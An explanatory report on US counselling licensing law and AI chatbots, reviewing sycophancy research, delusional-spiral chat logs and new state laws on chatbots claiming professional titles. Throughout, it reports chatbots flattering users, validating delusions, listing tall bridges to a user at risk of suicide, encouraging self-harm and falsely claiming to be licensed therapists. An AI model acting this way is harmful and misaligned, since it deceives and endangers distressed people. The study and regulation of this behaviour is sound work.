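# AI chatbots and the line between general advice and licensed counselling

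## What counts as counselling under licensing law, and what anyone may say

In the United States, each state decides who may work as a counsellor or psychotherapist. Most states reserve that work for licence holders and leave everyone else free to listen, comfort and advise. A bartender can listen to a customer talk about a divorce without a licence, but someone who treats that customer for depression needs one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have blurred this boundary because they hold long, private and sympathetic conversations about personal problems with anyone who opens the app, including people who are ill. Since 2025 several states, including Illinois and Nevada, have passed statutes aimed specifically at AI therapy. These add to much older licensing laws, whose ambiguities cause much of the difficulty with chatbots.

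### Who confides in chatbots, and why

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did, according to a chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of this use is probably on general-purpose assistants, which companies offer for any task and do not sell as mental health care. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, while about one in ten or fewer used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas.

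The figures for young people are higher. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million people when scaled up. An earlier survey by an overlapping team, which the Brown University School of Public Health (2025) announced the same month, put the share at about one in eight. Of the users in the newer survey, 42.8% went back at least monthly and 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. Those ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because a person in distress may not be able to tell good advice from agreeable advice. Among the same users, 63.3% had told nobody about it, which matters a good deal for enforcement.

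Part of the explanation is that therapists are scarce and expensive. SAMHSA (2025), the federal agency for mental health and substance abuse, estimated that 61.5 million US adults had a mental illness in 2024 and that 52.1% of them received any treatment, leaving more than 29 million without any. At the end of 2025, about 137 million people lived in areas the government classes as short of mental health professionals, where supply met about 27% of the need, according to *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, a table from the health policy research organisation KFF. An area generally qualifies when it has at least 30,000 residents for each psychiatrist, according to the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health, so the classification measures the supply of doctors better than the supply of counsellors.

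Cost is harder to measure, but *SB 903* (2026), a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of a bill on AI in psychotherapy, cites research in which nearly half of adults with mental health needs report barriers to care such as money, stigma and scarcity. The shortage of care matters in deciding where the line between advice and counselling should go, because people who lose access to a chatbot may have only a friend to talk to, or nobody, rather than a therapist.

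The shortage does not fully explain why people use chatbots. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for it. Many users therefore seem to be adding a chatbot to professional care rather than replacing it. The shortage is also not evidence that a chatbot is an adequate substitute.

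### How a practice act works

States license counsellors for much the same reason they license electricians. Customers cannot easily judge the work beforehand, and bad work can do lasting damage. The American Psychological Association made this argument about chatbots in a late 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. In the letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the association calls consumer protection the "fundamental purpose" of licensing.

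A practice act is a statute that sets up a licensed profession. It usually defines an activity, names the people who may perform it, exempts certain others, creates a board and sets penalties. New York's act for counsellors and several related professions, the New York State Education Department's *Article 163*, is fairly typical. It requires applicants for a counsellor's licence to have a master's degree, complete 3,000 hours of supervised experience after the degree, pass an exam and be of "good moral character". The Texas Legislature's *Licensed Professional Counselor Act* requires the same number of hours.

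Under New York's education law (FindLaw, *Practice of a profession*), a licence allows its holder to practise and use the professional title, and makes them subject to discipline for misconduct. A counsellor who harms a client can lose their licence and livelihood, but the company behind a chatbot has no licence for a board to revoke. Users do not always notice the difference. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose assistants for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the health privacy rules binding licensed therapists also covered their chats. The sample was small and came from one online recruitment service, so the study shows that this misunderstanding exists but not how common it is.

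The reach of a practice act depends on how it defines the practice, and legislators have written these definitions very broadly. In New York, mental health counselling covers the "amelioration" or "treatment" of "a disability, problem, or disorder of behavior, character, development, emotion, personality or relationships" through "verbal or behavioral methods". Read literally, that includes a mother talking her son through a breakup. A second part of the definition adds the use of assessment instruments, counselling and psychotherapy to treat dysfunctions and disorders. This narrows the definition somewhat but is partly circular, because it defines counselling by reference to counselling. Texas goes further, defining counselling as assisting a client "through a therapeutic relationship" towards "mental, emotional, physical, social, moral, educational, spiritual, or career-related development".

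New York's definition of psychotherapy is narrower. It requires the treatment of a disorder by verbal and behavioural methods, within "interpersonal relationships", and with the intent of helping people change maladaptive attitudes or behaviour. These elements are hard to apply to a chatbot. A general-purpose assistant usually does not know whether its user has a disorder, and it is debatable whether a person can have an interpersonal relationship with software. An enforcer would presumably have to look to the company for intent, and the company can reply that it intended to build a general-purpose assistant.

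Practice acts use two kinds of protection, and the difference matters in later attempts to regulate chatbots. Practice protection reserves an activity, such as psychotherapy, for licence holders. Title protection reserves a name, such as "psychologist", without restricting what people do under other names. New York does both in one clause: only a person with a licence or an exemption may practise mental health counselling or use the title "mental health counselor", and only a licence holder may add the word "licensed". A New York psychiatrist can therefore counsel patients under a medical licence but may not use the title "licensed mental health counselor". Illinois relies more on title protection, and its counselling act, in FindLaw's *Exemptions*, exempts members of unregulated human-service occupations as long as they avoid the protected titles.

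A licence permits only certain activities, which lawyers call its scope of practice. New York counsellors, for example, need a separate privilege to diagnose patients and write treatment plans based on a diagnosis, and they risk a misconduct charge if they do so without it. So even within the licensed professions, the state distinguishes talking with a client about a problem from diagnosing an illness.

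### What anyone may say

Definitions this broad would be unworkable without exemptions. The American Counseling Association's *Licensure Requirements for Professional Counselors* (2016) found exemptions in every state statute that licenses or certifies counsellors. The common ones covered members of other licensed professions, students under supervision, clergy, government employees and attorneys.

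New York's list, in the New York State Senate's *Exemptions* (2025), is longer and more useful for thinking about chatbots. It exempts pastoral counselling by clergy within their ministry, as well as "individuals, churches, schools, teachers, organizations, or not-for-profit businesses" that provide "instruction, advice, support, encouragement, or information". It also lets people without a licence offer peer services, "general advice and guidance", and help with "difficult day to day problems" such as finding work. The state's psychology law, also published by the New York State Senate, repeats the exemption for advice and support almost word for word.

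The reasons for these exemptions differ. A board that supervised what a priest may tell a parishioner would be supervising religion, which the First Amendment makes very hazardous for a state. The value of peer support comes from the helpers' own experience of mental illness or addiction, not from a degree, so a degree requirement would abolish it. Self-help books and leaflets address the public, so there is no individual client for a licence to protect, and requiring a licence to publish would raise obvious free speech problems. California's SB 903, the 2026 bill on AI in psychotherapy, would exempt all three on certain conditions. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarises the conditions in the bill's definitions: religious counselling must be explicitly faith-based, peer support must involve no clinical intervention, and self-help material must not claim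 to offer psychotherapy.

None of this settles how a regulator should treat software that gives advice, support and encouragement on request. New York's exemption arguably covers it because "organizations" is a broad term, though a lawyer for the state would point out that the drafters named not-for-profit businesses and left out commercial ones. But the prohibition covers it just as well, because a chatbot that helps a user feel less anxious is also ameliorating a problem of emotion by verbal methods. When the same conversation fits both the prohibition and the exemption, some further fact has to decide the matter, which could be a diagnosis, a claim to offer therapy, a clinical technique or a continuing relationship. New York's legislators never had to choose among these for a machine.

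### What a state can do without a new AI law

A state that wants to act against a chatbot today has three main routes, and none of them requires a statute about AI.

The New York State Education Department's *Part 31* lets anyone with reasonable cause file a written complaint of unlicensed practice. The department can then order the offender to stop, hold a hearing at which it must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The attorney general can seek an injunction or prosecute. The department's *Article 130 General Provisions Subarticle 4, Unauthorized Acts* makes unlicensed practice a felony and misuse of a title a misdemeanour, and a prosecutor has to prove only one prohibited act. Misuse of a title is much easier to prove than unlicensed practice. A screenshot can show that a chatbot used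 a reserved title, while proving practice means persuading a hearing officer that a particular conversation was treatment and not encouragement. The $5,000 ceiling is also trivial for a large AI company unless the hearing officer counts each conversation as a separate violation.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses counsellors, family therapists and clinical social workers, can likewise fine unlicensed practitioners up to $5,000. In August 2026 it reported only a few complaints about AI in the previous year, and the three it described all concerned therapists' own use of AI, such as using it to write notes without a client's consent. Licensing enforcement depends largely on complaints, and users who find a chatbot's advice helpful and have told nobody about it are unlikely to file any. The board also warned that under SB 903 it would be unclear which of four boards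 would handle a chatbot that offered therapy without naming a profession.

Consumer protection law offers a second route. A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission can sue over a deceptive practice, meaning a misleading claim to consumers, whether or not a licence is involved. The enforcer has to decide only whether the company or its product misled people, not what counts as counselling. That makes the case simpler, but because it depends on a misleading claim, this route is much harder to use against a chatbot that describes itself accurately and then gives dangerous encouragement.

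Injury claims are brought by the people harmed or their families, not by the state, though commonly in state courts and under state law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes several. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, and his mother sued over a Character.AI chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed therapist. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT validated the suicidal thoughts of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died. A family can win such a case without showing that the chatbot practised therapy, but it generally has to prove that the product caused the injury, and it can sue only after someone has been hurt.

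### What a good line would have to do

A state that finds these powers too weak can draw a new line, and legislators have proposed many. Any new line should meet three tests, and failing even one makes it a poor line.

An enforcer must be able to prove a violation with evidence it can realistically get. Advertisements and product labels are public, but conversations are private and the company holds the logs. A phrase that is harmless to one user may also be dangerous to another. If a rule forbids "therapy" without defining it, the enforcer has to distinguish treatment from support, which was New York's old problem.

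The rule must also comply with the Constitution. Counselling is mostly talk, as is everything a chatbot does in a text window, so a ban on certain conversations may restrict speech. If a court applies strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, the state has to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The broad definitions in practice acts are badly suited to meeting that test. Exemptions make the rule even harder to defend, because the state will have to explain why a chatbot may not say what a pastor or a friend may.

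Finally, the rule has to address the harm that actually occurs. Families and clinicians most often allege that a chatbot agreed with someone it should have challenged, endorsing a delusion, a plan for self-harm or a growing dependence on the chatbot itself. This validation-driven harm can happen in a conversation that never mentions therapy, on a product that never claims to provide it. Licensing law developed in response to a different danger, unqualified people setting themselves up as professionals. Even if a state perfectly enforced a ban on that in every app, chatbots could still agree with users in harmful ways.

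## How a chatbot's agreement can harm the person confiding in it

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT and similar chatbots, to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. It is often harmless. Too much encouragement before a job interview, for example, does little damage. But sycophancy can be dangerous when a user confides something that needs to be challenged.

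Good experiments show that a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot changes how people judge their own conduct. The claim that chatbots cause psychosis or suicide has weaker support, from case reports, lawsuits and chat logs that users volunteered, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often it happens.

### Where the agreement comes from

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict text. They then collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust the model to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. This later stage, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, does much to make a chatbot polite and useful. It also rewards agreement, because people tend to rate an answer more highly when it takes their side, so a chatbot can become sycophantic without its developers intending it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional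 Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe sycophancy as a natural result of this training and add that users also engage more with agreeable chatbots.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. The BBC's headline used the word "dangerously". The withdrawal is evidence that a chatbot's agreeableness depends on its developer's choices and that the developer can reverse them. However, GPT-4o still did badly in later tests.

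A chatbot also usually hears only one side of a quarrel. A woman describing a fight with her sister chooses which of the sister's words to repeat, and the chatbot cannot check with the sister. A friend often knows both people, or at least remembers how the story went last time. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. So agreement tends to narrow an account that was already one-sided.

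The same researchers measured how common the habit is. They gave 11 leading models three sets of prompts and used another model, whose judgements they validated, to classify whether each reply endorsed the user's action. Across the sets, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. The voters had blamed the writer of every post in the set, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Another set held 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

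The Reddit comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the models and people. Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose writers the voters had already judged to be at fault, so the human rate of endorsement is zero by design, and a typical friend would surely side with the writer some of the time. Even so, a model that backs the person at fault half the time is a poor adviser.

### What one conversation can change

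Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, registering their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where online voters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a live chatbot set up to be either agreeable or critical.

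In the live experiment, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 62% and 43% for feeling in the right and 28% and 21% for willingness to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

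This is the firmest finding in the literature, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one chatbot or the other. However, both chatbots took a side, and there was no neutral version for comparison, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, and some of the gap probably comes from critical chatbots making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

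Participants rated the agreeable version's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and those who thought it objective were swayed more. Users reward agreement with high ratings and repeat visits. Developers train on ratings and earn money from visits, so they have an incentive to make the next model agreeable too. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, which seems right for any company that competes on how much users like its product.

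In one experiment, which matters for several of the laws discussed later, the researchers told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of them. Readers trusted the replies labelled as AI less and rated their advice lower, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much. A notice reminding users that they are talking to software would therefore probably do little against this harm, though it may well be worth having for other reasons.

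### How agreement builds up over time

Eight rounds is short compared with the worst reported cases, which involve weeks of use and thousands of messages. Chandra and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show how agreement could accumulate over a long exchange.

In the model, a user starts out thinking that a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is equally likely to be true or false. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more confident she is in one answer, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule,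 the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Under these settings, each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 in the direction it points. If she starts at even odds and misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve, her odds on the false belief reach about 130 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. The danger is a feedback loop in which a few misleading replies make her slightly more confident, so she voices the false belief more often, and a sycophantic chatbot supplies more support for it each time.

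Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became 99% sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

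They also tried two remedies, which reduced the spirals but did not end them. The first limited the chatbot to choosing among true facts, and the second made the user fully aware that the chatbot might be flattering her. A chatbot that reports only true facts can still mislead by choosing which ones to report, so a rule requiring accuracy would leave part of the problem in place.

A simulation cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it does show that it can happen to users who are neither ill nor foolish, contrary to what public discussion often assumes. The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot. Real users have relatives, doctors and colleagues who may tell them that they are wrong, which probably protects most people, but only if those others know what the user has come to believe. Secrecy is therefore a risk, and most of the young users whom McBain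 and colleagues surveyed had told nobody.

People can also come to depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Different groups used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start.

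This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the subject at random, but each participant decided how long to talk, and people who are becoming lonelier may talk more. Average use was about five minutes a day, far below that of the people in the reported disasters. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the drop just as well as the chatbot could.

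In one experiment, people assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, dependence was greatest for those assigned impersonal subjects, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. If these findings hold up, a law that regulates only conversations resembling therapy would miss many users who are becoming dependent.

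### What a therapist does with the same confession

Good therapists constantly validate people's feelings, but they also test the beliefs behind them. If a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him, a therapist can tell him that his fear makes sense given that belief, then ask what he saw, what else might explain it, and whether he is sleeping. A chatbot trained on approval ratings is good at validating the fear but inclined to skip the questions, which are less pleasant and earn fewer high ratings.

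In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten professional guidelines and treatment manuals from the United States and Britain (LLMs are large language models). Common recommendations included that therapists should not collude with delusions or enable suicidal thinking, and that they should redirect clients, which includes challenging their thinking when appropriate.

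The researchers then tested whether chatbots could do this. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two prompts for each of five symptoms, including delusions, suicidal thoughts and mania. The researchers gave these to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, along with instructions summarising the guidelines, to give the models the best possible chance. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model stayed below 80%. The models did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. In one prompt, the user claims to be dead and wonders why everyone is behaving normally. All the models invited the user to say more, and none pointed out that the user was alive.

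Five chatbots that companies or users offered to the public for therapy or support did worse, at around 50%. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, two of them expressed sympathy or simply carried on, then listed some. A human listener would have known not to give such an agreeable answer.

The same paper shows that a chatbot can be too accepting of a user's beliefs and still too harsh about the user's diagnosis. Moore and colleagues gave models 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asked questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75% of the time.

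The study used only ten prompts, and the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. It is better evidence of how therapists and chatbots of that period differed in handling delusions than of how any current chatbot behaves.

### The evidence that chatbots help

In some studies, however, people rated chatbots' advice above that of human advisers. For *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions that the public had posted on a website where licensed therapists answer, and put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. They asked 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers without telling them that some came from an AI. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers higher than those from the website, and the therapists also rated them more professionally acceptable. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026)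 describes a similar result for newspaper advice. In an experiment by Howe and colleagues, participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of the columnists who had originally replied, and judged ChatGPT's more balanced, empathetic and helpful.

These results are probably correct, but they measure something close to what sycophancy produces. Two of the five qualities that Wang and colleagues asked everyone to rate were whether an answer was encouraging and whether it was accepting and free of judgement. An answer that wrongly sided with the questioner could score very well on both. The researchers also checked every answer for harmful content beforehand, so the study had no chance of capturing dangerous advice. Each question got a single reply, so the study also could not capture harm that builds up over weeks.

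About three quarters of the users among the raters would still rather take their own problems to a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general mental health information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions.

The 2025 trial of Therabot is stronger evidence because it measured symptoms. Heinz and colleagues trained a language model on curated mental health dialogues and gave it to adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders for four weeks. Participants' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. In 2025, Moore and colleagues knew of no other randomised trial of a language model acting as a therapist.

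Being better than a waiting list is a low bar, although it is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get nothing. A larger problem is that the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots. Moore and colleagues point out that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. These are the people whom a chatbot's agreement is most likely to hurt. A second model also watched for signs of crisis, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent so that they could correct unsafe advice. General-purpose assistants have no such clinical review. The trial shows that a chatbot built for the purpose can help fairly stable people under close supervision.

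People also report benefits from unsupervised use. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of more than a thousand users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which some credited it with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. They cite another survey in which more than half of the people with mental health conditions who used chatbots for support found them helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. People who came to serious harm are less likely to answer surveys, but these reports are still good reason to think that a law that simply removed chatbots from distressed people would deprive some of them of help.

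### Delusions and suicidal crises

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues retell his story from press reports. They write that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases and that reporters had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

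*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the full chat logs of 19 people who had been through such spirals, most of whom had talked to GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and used a language model to label every message. In a sample checked by hand, the model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, although people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send such messages.

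Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of those cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, but in 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Their replies to violent thoughts were also inconsistent, and the paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged such thoughts, 17% in one place and a third in another. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

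These logs record some terrible conversations in far more detail than any news report. They don't establish how unusual those conversations were, because the users were volunteers who said a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. There is also no set of ordinary logs for comparison, so sycophantic messages may be nearly as common in conversations that end well.

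*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, used the same material to test newer models. It selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in which the chatbot had behaved badly, gave each model the conversation up to a given user message, and scored its reply. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Replies in the original logs | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
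|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claiming a personal bond with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The first column looks worse than it should because the researchers chose those passages for their bad replies. GPT-4o had written most of them and did much better on a second run. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and shows a large improvement by OpenAI. Every model showed some of these behaviours, and other companies' models varied a great deal. One version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, still produced delusional content in about 70% of replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a personal bond with users about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

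Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user from 30.0% to 41.1%. Companies that test their chatbots on single questions, and regulators who try only a few prompts, will therefore miss some of the danger. The test was partly artificial because the user's next message always came from the old log, whatever the new model had replied. In a real conversation, a firmer chatbot might have changed what the user said next, or the user might have left for a more agreeable one.

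Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 (0.013%) in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. In 18 of them the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms already present or emerging, and in only three it seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients whose notes mentioned AI in other ways, so people may be most vulnerable early in the illness.

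That pattern fits the account in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that a user's existing vulnerability and a chatbot's sycophancy work together. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a similar case. A man in his thirties had a psychotic episode that his doctors attributed to drugs, and during it his chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. In such a case, the chatbot may have prolonged the illness or made it more dangerous without starting it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a recent literature review, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. That is a fair reading of the clinical evidence, though the experiments on judgement make a worsening effect quite plausible.

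### Why nobody knows how common it is

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an estimated 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to a passage that Bergson and colleagues quote. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, cites company data indicating that more than a million ChatGPT users showed signs of severe mental distress.

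These numbers are counts of people who are in trouble while using ChatGPT, whether or not it caused the trouble. Some people in any very large group will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, so some ChatGPT users would be too even if it did them no harm. The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues is barely comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%, although they suggest that the two converge. Their figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose notes record that a chatbot made psychosis worse. OpenAI's is the share of all users in one week whose messages look like psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. The hospital figure is also probably too low, since it depends on a clinician having asked about chatbots and written down the answer.

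Estimating a true base rate would require counting new episodes of illness among chatbot users and similar people who do not use chatbots, or among users of more and less agreeable models. No study here does that. The evidence on suicide is weaker still, because what is public consists largely of news reports and lawsuits, such as those over the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, in which the families' lawyers naturally quote the most damaging messages. Despite these gaps, 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" in December 2025.

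The companies could do much of the missing research, since they hold the conversations and know which model produced them. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues ask developers to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities. Until developers do, outsiders will mostly learn about cases from users who volunteer, families who sue and doctors who think to ask their patients about chatbot use.

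## Rules on what a chatbot claims to be

The simplest rule a state can adopt governs only what a chatbot claims to be. The chatbot may talk to a user about grief, panic or a failing marriage at any length, but neither it nor its maker may say or imply that it is a licensed professional. This extends title protection from people to software. Under this rule, the state does not have to define counselling. Nobody can yet show how often chatbots harm people, but the rule does not depend on such evidence, because a false claim to hold a licence is wrong even if it harms nobody.

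California and Tennessee have each passed a law restricting what a chatbot can claim to be, and Nevada restricts similar claims as part of a wider law on AI therapy. Pennsylvania is using its medical licensing act for the same purpose, and other enforcers are using ordinary consumer protection law.

### California and Tennessee

California's first restrictions on professional titles date to 1980, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became the new law. It notes that the restrictions explicitly applied only to misrepresenting individuals or corporations as medical providers, and a chatbot is neither. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) describes the bill more mildly, as one that "clarifies" the reach of the existing rules. Under either description, developers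 can no longer argue that the rules exclude chatbots, because the law took effect in January 2026.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends every existing rule that stops unlicensed people from using a health profession's "terms, letters, or phrases" to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them in its "advertising or functionality". "Functionality" seems to cover the chatbot's own replies, so a company with compliant advertising could still break the law if its chatbot tells a user that it is a psychologist. A separate clause bars wording that implies the advice comes from a licensed human. Each use of a barred term is a separate violation.

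The licensing board for the profession enforces the law and can ask a court for an injunction. The false title usually determines which board is responsible. In California, the Medical Board handles false claims to be a psychiatrist, and the Board of Behavioral Sciences handles false claims to be a marriage and family therapist. The Board of Behavioral Sciences found SB 903, the state's bill on AI in psychotherapy, unclear about which board is responsible.

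The boards' preparations look modest. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists a newsletter item and, as needed, work with the state's consumer affairs department on a new enforcement code. If the boards wait for complaints, they will probably receive few.

Tennessee's SB 1580 took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the legal site LexBlog. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and individuals can sue without waiting for the state to act. Tennessee law already defines a qualified mental health professional, according to the law blog Healthcare Law Insights, so the legislature did not need to write a new list of titles.

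Tennessee's rule also covers claims about ability, because it includes the words "able to act as". An advertisement that describes an app as software but promises it can do a psychologist's job would probably break Tennessee's law, though it might comply with California's.

Tennessee's wording is weaker on the chatbot's own replies. According to the Tennessee Department of Health's summary, the bill as introduced banned developing or deploying a system "that advertises or represents" itself as a professional. The signed version instead bars the developer or deployer from advertising or representing the system as one. If the summary is accurate, the change matters because a court would now have to decide whether a chatbot's reply to one user in a private chat is a statement by the company "to the public". A company could argue that it is not, though I would not expect one to rely on that argument.

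Both laws are too new for courts to have settled their meaning, so the less certain entries in this table are inferences from the wording.

| Statement | California, AB 489 | Tennessee, SB 1580 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement: "Meet your licensed AI psychologist" | Barred | Barred |
| Advertisement: "It's only software, but it can do a psychologist's job" | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| Reply in a private chat: "I'm a licensed psychologist" | Barred | Unclear |
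| Reply in a private chat: "You're right, your family is against you" | Allowed | Allowed |

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State, acting for the State Board of Medicine, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under a licensing statute much older than chatbots. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the governor's office called this the first action of its kind in the United States.

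The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the evidence, which is one conversation. An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account with his government email address, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose one named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the character he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

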